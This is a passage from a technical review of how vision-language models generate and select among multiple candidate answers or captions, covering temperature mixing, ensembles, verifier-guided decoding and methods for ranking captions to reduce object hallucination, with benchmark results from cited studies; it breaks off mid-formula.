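Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, mapped this trade-off for four text-only models on code, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of at least 16 temperatures. For nearly every question, the success rate had a single peak as temperature varied. The models solved some questions every time at temperature zero and succeeded less often as the temperature rose. They always failed the others at zero and did best at some higher temperature, so a little randomness can help a model solve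 a question it would otherwise fail.

Because the peaks differ, mixing temperatures within one pool can help. If two hard questions have different best temperatures, splitting N draws between those temperatures gives each question N/2 draws at its best success rate, *P_E*. A compromise temperature gives both questions all N draws at a lower rate, *P_C*. When both rates are small, coverage depends on the expected number of correct draws, so splitting wins only if *P_E* is more than twice *P_C*. Orly and colleagues found that the peaks for questions of similar difficulty usually overlapped too much for splitting to win. The best mixture beat each fixed temperature by about 10% at some pool sizes, but a single temperature tuned to the pool size recovered most of the gain.

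Tuning the temperature to the pool size works because the choice makes much difference only for the few questions that need roughly as many attempts as the pool provides. With 16 draws at any sensible temperature, a question that needs thousands of attempts will almost certainly fail, and one that needs two will almost certainly succeed.

*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) makes a stronger case for mixing temperatures. On AIME 2025, a 30-problem mathematics competition, going from 1,024 to 13,312 samples at one temperature solved no additional problems. Varying the temperature improved the text model Qwen3-4B's result by 6.67%, or two problems. The two studies are compatible, since mixing helps more when the single temperature is badly chosen, but two problems are weak evidence for a general rule.

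### Changed questions and changed images

A system can also vary the input by rewording the question or altering the image. *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) compared several kinds of variation on six benchmarks. The experiments used Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model, with votes over two to six answers. Only some of the questions had images.

| Source of variation | Questions on which candidates disagreed | Average gain over one answer |
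|---|---|---|
| Same question, resampled | 22.8% | 0.9 points |
| Paraphrased question | 27.4% | 1.8 points |
| Question with added typos | 37.8% | 1.2 points |

Typos caused the most disagreement among candidates, but paraphrases improved accuracy the most. A paraphrase keeps the correct answer the same and may make it easier to find, while a typo can damage the question. Disagreement alone is therefore a poor target when choosing how to generate candidates.

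On MMMU, where every question has an image, a single answer scored 66.1%. Voting raised this to 67.1% with resampling, 67.6% with slightly altered images and 68.1% with paraphrases. Altering the image and the wording together gave 65.1%. With about 400 questions, one percentage point is about four questions, so this ordering could easily change in another sample. The image changes were very mild, with rotations of up to 3 degrees and brightness or contrast shifts of up to 5%.

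*Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2025) used stronger changes, including blur, noise and geometric distortion, on SmolVLM2, an open model with 2.2 billion parameters. It compared eight answers produced by temperature sampling with eight answers to altered inputs, generated at temperature zero. Across nine benchmarks, voting averaged 36.4% with temperature sampling and 40.9% with altered inputs, both below the unaided model's 43.8%.

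Those averages are misleading. The model scored 0.0% on two of the benchmarks before any voting, and voting cut its score on another from 68.5% to about 3%. Such extreme failures probably come from how the answers are formatted or parsed for scoring. Without those three benchmarks and the captioning benchmark, the averages are 63.4% for the unaided model, 63.2% with temperature sampling and 64.7% with altered inputs. Altered inputs still score highest, about 1.5 points above temperature sampling.

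One of the remaining benchmarks, AMBER, tests hallucination, here with yes-or-no questions. Voting over altered inputs raised accuracy from 68.7% to 72.7%, compared with 70.4% for temperature sampling. This result is more relevant to hallucination than a mathematics score, but it provides little evidence about which objects a model would mention unprompted in a caption.

Most of the benefit seems to come from altering the text. In a related test, Kaya and colleagues averaged the model's next-word probabilities over 16 altered inputs, which produces one answer instead of a pool of candidates. Altering only the text raised the nine-benchmark average from 43.8% to 48.2%, and adding image changes brought it to 48.3% at best. Image changes alone gave 43.5%. The format problems affect these averages too, but neither study gives much reason to expect small distortions to make a VLM recount the mugs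 correctly.

### Several models

Different models share many errors, which limits how often one can correctly answer a question that another gets wrong, even though their training data and image encoders differ. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) collected answers from 17 VLMs in eight families, such as Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL. On VQAv2, a set of short-answer questions about photographs, the average correctness correlation was 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. Part of this correlation arises because some questions are easy or hard for every model. All 17 models were right on 42% of the questions.

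Bugaud summarises the correlations as an effective number of voters, which was 2.9. It would be 17 if the models were uncorrelated and 1 if they were identical. A vote that gave more weight to accurate models reached 86.7%, barely above the best single model at 86.3%. Choosing the best available answer to each question would have reached 95.1%. On 2.5% of questions, the best model was right and the majority was wrong. Five of the 17 models came from the Qwen2.5-VL family, so a mistake common to that family would get at least five votes.

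Studies of text-only models found similar patterns. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. If that holds for VLMs, ensembles will become less diverse as their members improve.

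In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%. The 98.4% may partly reflect lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice. Shared misconceptions explain why the vote did worse than the best model.

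These results favour choosing ensemble members based on the errors they make rather than simply adding more models. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) does this using focal diversity, which measures how rarely the other models fail when a given model fails, averaged across the models.

### Trusting the most certain model

An ensemble also needs a selector that can recognise when a minority is right. Tong and colleagues propose trusting whichever model is most consistent with itself. Each model answers a question 16 times. If there are *K* options and the shares of its answers that go to each are *s₁* to *s_K*, its normalised entropy is

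$$\tilde{H} = \frac{s_1\log(1/s_1) + \dots + s_K\log(1/s_K)}{\log K},$$

which is 0 if all 16 answers agree and 1 if they spread evenly over the options. The rule returns the most common answer of the model with the lowest entropy. For instance, a model whose answers split 14–2 between two of four options has an entropy of 0.27, and one that splits 8–5–3 has 0.74, so the first model decides. With only one model, the rule is the same as majority voting.

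| Ensemble, average over six benchmarks | Best single model | Majority vote | Entropy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four families, 7 to 12 billion parameters | 61.3% | 63.8% | 66.6% |
| Four Qwen2.5-VL sizes, 3 to 72 billion | 69.9% | 68.8% | 71.7% |

The entropy rule beat voting by about 2.8 points in both ensembles. It helped most when the models were unequal in ability. On MathVista, voting between the 3-billion- and 72-billion-parameter models scored 73.2%, well below the 80.6% the larger model scored alone, while the entropy rule scored 84.8%. When the models were closer in ability, voting was sometimes slightly better, as on ScienceQA with the four families (85.5% against 85.3%).

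The comparison with the best single model favors the ensemble, which uses 64 answers per question, whereas the single-model figures appear to be averages over individual answers. Voting over 16 answers from the largest Qwen model alone might close some of the 1.8-point gap, though large models gained little from voting elsewhere in the study.

The theory behind the rule makes the strong assumption that whenever one model gives the correct answer a higher probability than another does, it also has lower entropy. A model that repeats the same misreading 16 times breaks this assumption, and the rule then selects it over a less certain model that is right. Tong and colleagues show that more accurate models tend to have lower entropy on average, which is weaker than the question-by-question relationship the proof requires. Even with the assumption, the proof guarantees an advantage over voting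 at every level of error correlation only if the best model is at least as accurate as a vote among independent models. Otherwise, voting can do better when errors are weakly correlated.

A small classifier trained on labelled questions can learn when low entropy is misleading. Adding one raised the averages by another 1.1 and 0.9 points. Both versions need a fixed set of options to calculate the entropy, so neither applies directly to captions.

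### Letting a verifier steer generation

In every method so far, the generator finishes its answers before selection begins. A verifier can instead score partial answers to determine which ones the generator continues. This may find solutions that ordinary sampling would miss, but it also lets the verifier's mistakes affect which candidates end up in the pool.

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this trade-off in text-only reasoning. Beam search, the usual approach, keeps only the highest-scoring partial answers at each step. The paper's method instead takes a proposed next step from the generator and accepts it with probability (*VQ*)^*α*. Here *V* is a verifier's estimate that the step is correct, *Q* is a second model's estimate that continuing from it will reach the right answer, and *α* sets how strongly the scores count. After five rejections,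 the method picks one of the rejected steps at random, favouring those with higher scores. It builds several chains independently this way and takes a majority vote.

The comparison between pools used 100 questions each from MATH and the harder OlympiadBench. Diversity here is one minus the average ROUGE-L overlap, so it measures differences in wording.

| Method | MATH diversity | MATH coverage | OlympiadBench diversity | OlympiadBench coverage |
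|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.487 | 80% | 0.551 | 46% |
| Beam search, step scores | 0.147 | 78% | 0.177 | 43% |
| Beam search, predicted outcomes | 0.140 | 82% | 0.168 | 46% |
| Verifier-guided sampling, *α* = 5 | 0.284 | 85% | 0.436 | 52% |

All three guided methods narrowed the pool of candidates, and beam search narrowed it most. Beam search with predicted outcomes had less than a third of the diversity of ordinary sampling but covered at least as many questions. Verifier-guided sampling also had less varied wording than ordinary sampling, and it covered five or six more of the 100 questions. Differences this small are uncertain, but they suggest that variety in wording is a poor guide to coverage. A narrower pool can be better if the verifier steers it toward correct answers.

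A verifier can also fill the pool with worse candidates. Fadeeva and colleagues used a step verifier trained on mathematics. On the text-only questions in ScienceQA, beam search with its step scores reached 44.8%, compared with 56.0% for a single unguided answer. Some of the drop came from correct steps that scored well but made no progress, such as restating the problem. Verifier-guided sampling with *α* = 10 reached 70.3% on the same questions, helped by the outcome estimates and by keeping some randomness.

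In a VLM, a verifier that misreads images in the same way as the generator could steer every reasoning chain towards the same false premise. The wrong candidates will already have passed its checks once, so if it also chooses the final answer, it will probably accept wrong ones more often than its error rate on ordinary samples suggests.

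## Ranking captions by whether the objects they name exist

Captions allow the most direct tests of whether ranking reduces hallucination, because each object a caption names is either in the image or not. Captions have no final answer to vote on, so they need a different kind of selector. Most of the experiments use LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023 that mentions an absent object in about half of its detailed captions. The results concern objects and provide little evidence about reasoning accuracy.

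### Asking for one word

The probability a model gives an object word is a poor guide to whether the object exists. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap*, compared LLaVA-1.5-7B's next-word probabilities with and without the image at each step of a caption. Removing the image changed the probabilities for object words a great deal in the first fifth of the caption but much less later, when object words were about ten times as likely to be hallucinations. A model that has described a table, plates and a cup may add a fork because forks often come next in such descriptions. Objects mentioned late also tend to be smaller and harder to see, which may explain part of the increase in hallucinations.

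Liu and colleagues therefore check objects without the caption. They show the model the image again with the instruction "Describe any element of the image with only one word or phrase." They use the probability that it answers "fork" as the confidence that the image contains a fork. An earlier sentence about plates in the caption cannot raise this probability, although the model may still give higher probability to words that are common in general.

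The one-word probability reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.69 for the word's original probability in the caption. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real object scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one, so 0.5 is chance.

### Choosing the highest average

The full method, called the Self-Validation Framework, turns these confidences into a ranking. It samples N detailed captions at a temperature of 0.5 and finds the object words in each by matching them against a list of about 500 nouns. If a caption *y* names *m* objects with confidences *c₁* to *c_m*, its score is the average,

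$$f(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j,$$

and best-of-N returns the caption with the highest score.

Averaging the one-word probabilities has a side effect because they are shares of a single total, so they reflect how prominent an object is as well as whether it exists. In an invented example, a kitchen photograph shows an oven, a person and a small spoon, but no dog. The confidences are 0.30 for the oven, 0.20 for the person, 0.02 for the spoon and 0.0001 for the dog.

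| Objects the caption names | Average confidence | Real objects named | Absent objects named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oven | 0.300 | 1 of 3 | 0 |
| Oven, person | 0.250 | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| Oven, person, spoon | 0.173 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Oven, person, dog | 0.167 | 2 of 3 | 1 |

The caption that names the fewest objects ranks first. The complete and correct caption scores only slightly higher than the one that mentions the dog, even though the confidence score for the spoon is 200 times the score for the dog.

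Liu and colleagues tested the method on 500 COCO images with four models. The table also includes a second strategy, which filters and merges three captions instead of selecting one. F1 combines precision and recall for objects into one score, and higher is better.

| Model | One caption: CHAIR-S / F1 | Best of 10: CHAIR-S / F1 | Filtered and merged: CHAIR-S / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.0 / 75.1 | 28.8 / 76.7 | 22.8 / 76.1 |
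| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 45.8 / 77.0 | 24.0 / 77.2 | 21.2 / 76.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 60.8 / 71.6 | 34.2 / 74.5 | 13.2 / 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.6 / 74.4 | 16.6 / 72.7 | 8.4 / 70.6 |

Best-of-10 cut the share of captions that mention an object absent from the image by 42–53%. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of mentioned objects that are absent (CHAIR-I) fell from 15.4% to 7.3%. The captions stayed about as long, averaging 98 words compared with 101 before.

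As N rose from 1 to 10, LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-S fell from 50.2% to 28.8%, but its captions also named fewer real objects, with recall falling from 77.1% to 70.4%. Liu and colleagues label the 50.2% and 28.8% figures CHAIR-I, but these match the CHAIR-S values in the main results. Whether F1 improves depends on how precision treats repeated mentions of an object. The published F1 rises by 1.6 points, but taking precision as one minus CHAIR-I gives an F1 of roughly 81 at N = 1 and 80 at N = 10.

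The results were more favourable when GPT-4o-mini scored the captions from 1 to 10. Its average rating of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions rose from 8.5 to 8.9 for accuracy and from 8.7 to 9.1 for covering the main subjects, although F1 fell. This pattern is consistent with the selected captions mostly leaving out minor objects.

There is no figure for coverage, here the share of images with at least one hallucination-free caption among the ten, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors come from pools without such a caption and how many from poor ranking.

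### Merging several captions

The second strategy removes every sentence that names an object with a confidence of 0.01 or less, then asks the model to merge the remaining sentences into a final caption. In the kitchen example, it would remove the sentence that mentions the dog and keep the one that mentions the spoon. The final caption can be better than every candidate, so the usual limit set by coverage doesn't apply.

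Increasing the number of candidate captions from 1 to 10 raised recall from 63.3% to 66.7%, because the final caption can combine objects from several candidates. Most of the improvement came with the first three captions. Recall was still lower than the 70.4% achieved by best-of-10.

The filter accounts for the fall in hallucination. Merging unfiltered captions made hallucination worse, because the merged caption kept their errors along with their correct details. Raising the threshold to 0.01 cut CHAIR-S from 49.6% to 22.8%, but also cut recall from 77.8% to 66.7%. Removing whole sentences probably contributes to the lower recall, because a sentence with one doubtful object may also name several real ones.

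### The same captions with a weaker verifier

Liu and colleagues also replaced the one-word check with CLIPScore. CLIP is a model trained to match images with text, and CLIPScore measures how similar an object's name is to the image in CLIP's internal representation. CLIPScore's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.85 for the one-word check.

With the weaker verifier, hallucination was higher and recall was lower, both for best-of-N and for merging. This comparison is the cleanest available test of verifier reliability in captioning, because the generator, sampling and selection rules stayed the same. The better verifier was not simply stricter, since greater strictness alone would have reduced recall along with hallucination.

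The comparison is more convincing for best-of-N than for merging. Both verifiers used a filter threshold of 0.05, but CLIP similarities and word probabilities are on different scales, so the same threshold may not be equally strict for each.

### Ranking one sentence at a time

A selector that ranks complete captions cannot keep a caption's good sentences and discard its bad ones. In *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) instead rank candidates for each sentence as the model writes the caption. The generator samples *k* versions of the next sentence, a verifier scores the caption so far with each version added, and the highest-scoring version stays. The process repeats until the caption ends.

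An idealised calculation shows why ranking individual sentences can need fewer samples than ranking whole captions. Suppose a caption has five sentences, each free of hallucination half the time, and the verifier is perfect. A whole caption then has a 1 in 32 chance of being clean, so 30 captions give a 61% chance of at least one clean caption. With five versions of each sentence, the chance that every sentence has a clean version is (1 − 1/32)⁵, or 85%, from a sixth as much text. In the experiments, ranking five versions of each sentence also gave a lower CHAIR-I than ranking 30 complete captions.

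The score combines two verifiers:

$$s = w \cdot r_{\text{hal}} + (1-w) \cdot r_{\text{rec}}$$

The first, *r_hal*, rewards captions that contain no hallucinations. It is a version of PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter VLM, that Mañas and colleagues trained on pairs of better and worse responses. The second, *r_rec*, estimates recall by comparing the caption's nouns with the objects that a separate detection model finds in the image. A user can choose the weight *w* for each request without retraining. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,000 COCO images with *k* = 30.

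| Setting | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided model | 48.9% | 15.1% | 81.3% |
| *w* = 1, hallucination only | 18.2% | 4.5% | 76.0% |
| *w* = 0.5 | 22.5% | 5.3% | 78.6% |
| *w* = 0.25 | 32.6% | 7.7% | 81.6% |
| *w* = 0, recall only | 73.4% | 24.2% | 85.2% |

At *w* = 0.25, the captions name as many real objects as the unaided model's, and CHAIR-I is half as high. This is strong evidence that ranking can reduce hallucination without making captions less complete. At *w* = 0, which ranks for recall alone, almost three-quarters of captions name an object that isn't in the image.

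More search doesn't help without a verifier. Beam search with 30 beams, which looks for the most probable text, raised CHAIR-S to 55.0%. With the verifiers, larger values of *k* improved both precision and recall, but each caption took longer, at 6.8 seconds with *k* = 10 and 14.8 seconds with *k* = 30, compared with 1.4 seconds without ranking.

A second test of reliability replaced the trained hallucination verifier with SigLIP, a ready-made model similar to CLIP. At *w* = 1, CHAIR-S was 28.0% with SigLIP and 18.2% with the trained verifier, while recall was 73.7% and 76.0%, respectively. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' result, but the comparison is less controlled because the verifier influences which sentences the generator produces next and SigLIP could process only the latest sentence.

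A larger training set didn't guarantee a better verifier. Adding 83,000 more preference pairs, over twice the size of the original dataset, raised CHAIR-S at *w* = 0.5 from 22.5% to 29.7%.

The gains are smaller for models that already hallucinate less. With *w* = 1, the same verifiers cut CHAIR-S from 20.5% to 15.5% for Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, and recall fell from 71.5% to 69.5%.

### Is it better than stopping early?

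Naming fewer objects lowers CHAIR scores, so a fair test compares methods at the same recall. Lee (2026) made this comparison in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* for four versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that other researchers had trained to hallucinate less. Lee raised the probability of the end-of-text symbol in the original model, which made its captions end sooner, until its recall matched that of each trained version. For three of the four, this change alone reproduced 58% to 86% of the improvement in CHAIR-I on two sets of COCO images.

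Matching caption length instead reproduced at most 24%. The trained versions still wrote long captions, but they named fewer kinds of object and repeated objects they had already mentioned. So the stable length of Liu and colleagues' captions is weak evidence that the captions lost little content.

Lee didn't test ranking systems, but the results imply how well early stopping performs at several levels of recall. The values in the last column below are interpolated between those levels.

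| Method on LLaVA-1.5-7B | Recall | CHAIR-I | CHAIR-I from early stopping at that recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-validation, best of 10 | 70.4% | 7.3% | about 8.4% |
| Self-validation, filtered and merged | 66.7% | 5.3% | about 7.0% |
| Reward-guided decoding, *w* = 1 | 76.0% | 4.5% | about 10.5% |
| Reward-guided decoding, *w* = 0.5 | 78.6% | 5.3% | about 12.7% |

Reward-guided decoding is much better than early stopping. Best-of-10 self-validation has only a small advantage over early stopping, and that advantage is uncertain because the studies used different images and the unaided model's recall was about three points lower in Liu and colleagues' runs. Comparing the methods at equal losses of recall adjusts for this difference and puts early stopping at about 9.7%, which makes best-of-10 look somewhat better. A proper test would run both methods on the same images.

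### Backtracking when an object looks doubtful

Some systems check each phrase as the model writes it and try again if the check fails, rather than building a pool of complete captions. Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Generate, but Verify*, trained a single VLM, REVERSE, to both write and check the phrases. In their 1.3 million training examples, a "confident" symbol follows each correct phrase and an "unconfident" symbol follows each false one.

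REVERSE tracks the probability of the "unconfident" symbol as it writes. If this exceeds a threshold *τ*, the model goes back to the last confident phrase and samples again at a higher temperature. After 10 failed attempts it goes back to the start of the sentence, and after 50 it returns the text with a warning. It may also list the doubtful phrases in the prompt as a hint.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR-S fell from 50.0% to 37.0% at *τ* = 0.003 and to 13.6% at *τ* = 0.0003. On AMBER's 1,004 captioning images, the stricter threshold of 0.0003 cut recall from 51.0% to 26.9%. At 0.003, recall rose slightly to 52.2%, and the share of captions with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 30.4%. Nearly all of that drop came from resampling, since training alone reduced the share only to 36.3%.

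The stricter threshold had a similar effect on HaloQuest, a set of open-ended questions about images. Accuracy on questions that can't be answered from the image rose from 10.7% to 58.8%, but accuracy on visually difficult questions fell from 39.5% to 18.7%. The system declined to answer many questions it might have got right.

*CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) gets better results with a more direct check. When the model first names an object, the system shows it only the image and asks whether that object is there. The probability of "yes" separates real from hallucinated objects with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95. If the object fails the check, the system deletes it, bans the word and lets the model continue.

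The meaning of the score varies greatly between models. Refusing the riskiest 35% of objects requires a threshold of 0.75 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.9999 on Qwen3-VL-8B. CLOSE avoids the problem by setting the share of objects to refuse and ranking each new object against earlier ones. It also combines the yes-or-no answer with a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Comparing the two checks at the same 20% refusal rate gives a third test of reliability, on 500 COCO images with LLaVA-1.5-7B:

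| Check | AUROC | CHAIR-S | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.0% | 80.1% |
| Internal activations | 0.90 | 35.0% | 74.8% |
| Yes-or-no question | 0.93 | 30.6% | 76.4% |
| Both | 0.95 | 29.2% | 77.8% |

Again, the more reliable check led to captions that named fewer absent objects and more real ones. Refusing half of all objects lowered CHAIR-S to 3.6%, but also lowered recall to 53.7%.

AMBER allows a rough comparison of the methods at similar recall. With recall between 50% and 53%, 30.4% of captions contained a hallucination for REVERSE, 15.9% for reward-guided decoding at *w* = 1, and 9.6% for CLOSE at a 20% refusal rate. CLOSE also takes less time than drawing many candidates, at most 1.5 times as long as ordinary captioning in tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B.

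### Rescoring the next word with CLIP

Tamjidi, Dastmalchi and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hallucination Control in Large Vision-Language Models*, intervene even earlier, before the model has written the object. At each step they take the model's most likely next words and keep those that name objects. CLIP then scores how well "a photo of" each object matches the image. After putting CLIP's scores on the same scale as the model's, the method combines them as

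$$z' = H\,\tilde{\ell} + (1-H)\,z,$$

where *z* is the model's score for a word, *ℓ̃* is CLIP's rescaled score, and *H* measures the model's uncertainty among the candidate objects, from 0 (certain) to 1 (all equally likely).

With two candidates, such as "jacket" and "hoodie", if CLIP scores the model's less likely word higher, rescaling swaps the model's two scores. That word then wins whenever *H* is above 0.5, which is the case unless the model gives its top word more than about 89% of the probability. The method can therefore correct a mistake only when the model is less confident than that.

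CHAIR-S fell from 20.4% to 14.3% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 32.4% to 20.3% for MiniGPT-4. These scores aren't comparable with those in the other studies, where unaided LLaVA-1.5 has a CHAIR-S of about 50%. The study doesn't report recall, but GPT-4V's ratings for detail rose slightly on a separate set of 24 images.

CLIP was a weak verifier in Liu and colleagues' test. One likely reason it succeeded here is that the task is easier. CLIP only has to choose among a few alternatives for one position, and it has the most influence when the model is unsure. Using CLIP alone often made the results worse.

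Ten candidate words worked best, with a CHAIR-S of 14.3%. A set of three often lacked the correct word, while a set of 50 gave CLIP more chances to choose a wrong one and raised CHAIR-S to 16.0%.

### Agreement between captions

A selector can also rank captions without looking at the image, by measuring how much they agree. This extends majority voting to captions. Long, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, convert each caption into a vector that represents its meaning and stack the vectors into a matrix *M*. They then use singular value decomposition to find a simpler matrix *R* that keeps the main patterns the captions share, enough to account for 95% of the variation. The score of caption *i* is the length of what remains,

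$$h_i = \lVert M_i - R_i \rVert,$$

and the selector returns the caption with the smallest remainder.

The test used three small models and 300 driving scenes, reduced to low resolution to provoke more errors. GPT-4o labelled hallucinated sentences using the dataset's object annotations, and people checked the labels.

| Source of the captions | One caption free of hallucination | Selected caption free of hallucination |
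|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | 71% | 78% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 80% | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 73% |
| All three models | – | 87% |

Selecting among ten captions from one model gained 1 to 7 points. A pool of ten drawn from all three models did better than any single model's pool, probably because different models share fewer mistakes. Its lead over LLaVA's pool was six points, or 18 scenes, so the size of the lead is uncertain. Because the method relies on agreement, it can't detect an error when every model hallucinates the same object.

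Agreement also favours vague captions. In a published example with ten captions of one street, the caption with the lowest remainder, 0.050, mentioned parked cars, a person and light traffic, but no colours. Wording also has a large effect. Two captions that differed only in "street" and "street scene" had remainders of 0.058 and 0.086. Long and colleagues didn't measure recall, so some of the improvement may come from choosing less detailed captions.

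### Objects outside the word list

By default, self-validation finds objects with a noun list derived from the one CHAIR uses, so it checks the words that CHAIR scores. Liu and colleagues also tried using a list of 1,000 common nouns that the model had extracted from other captions, and asking the model to find the objects in each new caption. Both alternatives reduced hallucination, but by less than the default list did. The main results therefore probably overstate the benefit for objects in general.

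Wang and Lai tested CLOSE on 500 AMBER images with Qwen3-VL-8B. When CLOSE checked only the official vocabulary, the model sometimes replaced a banned object with an unlisted one, such as a toaster with a blender, and hallucinations outside the vocabulary rose from 153 to 210. Checking a much larger set of nouns cut total hallucinations from 312 to 9 but also lost 24% of real objects. Ranking doesn't ban words, but a selector that checks only a short list of objects could still prefer captions with hallucinations outside that list.

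CHAIR also counts some correct words as hallucinations, and these miscounts matter more as models improve. It can count the colour orange as the fruit, "tied" as the object *tie*, and "no dog" as a claim that there is a dog. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) excluded "orange" from its main analysis for this reason. Of the 440 hallucinations that CHAIR counted in Qwen3-VL-8B's original captions, Wang and Lai classed 127 as miscounts. After CLOSE refused 35% of objects, miscounts made up 123 of the remaining 137. The official CHAIR-S was still 24.4%, but without the miscounts it was 2.6%.

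## Selecting by votes, confidence and the model's own checks

Most reasoning benchmarks ask for a short final answer, so a selector can compare candidates without checking every object they mention. The selectors that take the least compute need no model besides the generator. They count how often it gives each answer, measure its confidence in each one, prompt it to judge its own answers, or test whether it repeats them when the image changes. Nearly all the evidence on these methods concerns accuracy, which reflects hallucination only indirectly.

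### When the most common answer ignores the image

Majority voting fails when a model relies more on its expectations than on the image. Zheng and Kurban (2026), in *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation*, give an example from ViLP, a benchmark that pairs an answer suggested by general knowledge with a different one supported by the image. The prompt mentions that a seed grows into a tree, but the image shows that the correct answer is "leaf". Of eight answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, five are "seed" and three are "leaf", so majority voting returns "seed".

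The model receives the image on every attempt, but the vote counts only final answers, so it doesn't show whether an answer came from the image or from the wording. Drawing more candidates won't help if "seed" is the model's most common answer.

The problem is harder to fix than the example suggests. On the full ViLP benchmark, voting scored 53.2%, and the best alternative that Zheng and Kurban tested on the same model scored 54.0%.

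### Measuring confidence

At each step, a model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Self-certainty, a measure from text-only work, scores an answer by how concentrated those probabilities are. For an answer of *T* tokens and a vocabulary of *n* tokens, it is

$$K = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{v=1}^{n}\log\frac{1}{n\,p_t(v)},$$

where *p_t(v)* is the probability of token *v* at step *t*. The score is 0 if the model finds every token equally likely, and it rises as the model commits to a few. A selector can return the answer with the highest score or use the scores to weight a vote.

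Weighting votes by confidence is much safer than returning the single most confident answer. Zheng and Kurban compared both approaches with an ordinary vote over 32 answers per question, using two 7-billion-parameter models on four benchmarks. Returning the answer with the highest self-certainty did worse than the ordinary vote in seven of the eight model-benchmark combinations. This is not surprising, since a model can be just as confident in a wrong answer as in a right one. Confidence-weighted votes stayed within 1.5 points of the ordinary vote, sometimes above and sometimes below.

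### Asking the model to judge its own answers

In self-verification, the generator reads its own candidates and picks one. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aha Moment Revisited*, tested it on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters: two versions of R1-VL, two of VLAA-Thinker, and VL-Rethinker. Developers had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train all five to reason. The test used 754 geometry questions from GeoQA and 1,000 from MathVista. Each model wrote four or eight answers, then chose among them with or without seeing the image again. The table gives average accuracy over the five models.

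| Benchmark and pool size | Self-verification with image | Self-verification without image | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQA, 4 answers | 41.0% | 41.9% | 47.0% |
| GeoQA, 8 answers | 42.3% | 43.2% | 50.0% |
| MathVista, 4 answers | 57.9% | 57.9% | 66.2% |
| MathVista, 8 answers | 59.1% | 57.7% | 67.5% |

Voting beat self-verification with the image in 19 of 20 comparisons. The exception was R1-VL-7B with four answers on GeoQA, where self-verification led by 0.3 points.

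Giving the verifier the image made no consistent difference to accuracy, which rose in nine comparisons, fell in ten and stayed the same in one. These results don't support Wu and colleagues' claim that the verifier performs better without the image. But a verifier that gains nothing from the image is not usefully checking the answers against it.

Some of the failure may come from the set-up. VLAA-Thinker-3B scored 44.2% on GeoQA with a single answer but only 23.5% when choosing among eight, partly because it tended to solve the question again instead of choosing. Each model also had to name its choice before giving a reason, which left little room to check the image first. The only model without reinforcement learning, Qwen2-VL-2B, was included in just one test, where self-verification and voting scored nearly the same (16.3% and 16.0%), so the study can't show whether reinforcement learning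 is responsible for the weak verification.

Wu and colleagues also looked for "aha moments", in which a model identifies a mistake partway through an answer and changes its approach. When the selected answer was wrong, the pool contained a correct answer with such a moment in 2.7% to 19.5% of cases, depending on the model. A selector that found all of these answers would therefore correct at most a fifth of the errors.

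A larger and newer model did better at judging its own answers, but only matched the vote. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on 1,837 multiple-choice video questions from Video-Holmes. The model wrote eight step-by-step answers to each question, then viewed frames from the video again and chose among them. Its choices scored 58.95%, compared with 58.90% for voting, although 78.8% of the sets of eight contained a correct answer. On candidates from another model, its choices and the vote both scored 59.55%. Scores this close suggest it may simply have picked the most common answer.

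### Testing an answer on altered images

If an answer comes from the image, it should stay the same when the image is changed in ways that leave the evidence intact, such as a slight rotation. Zheng and Kurban built a selector on this idea and then tested whether it worked because of the altered images.

The generator first writes eight step-by-step answers to the original question. The system then makes six altered images, using two kinds of crop, a masked background, a change in brightness or contrast, a small rotation and a change of scale. For each altered image, the generator writes four short answers with no reasoning, which brings the total to 8 + 6 × 4 = 32. With equal weight on each altered image, the score of answer *c* is

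$$g(c) = n(c) + \lambda\sum_{m=1}^{6}\rho_m(c),$$

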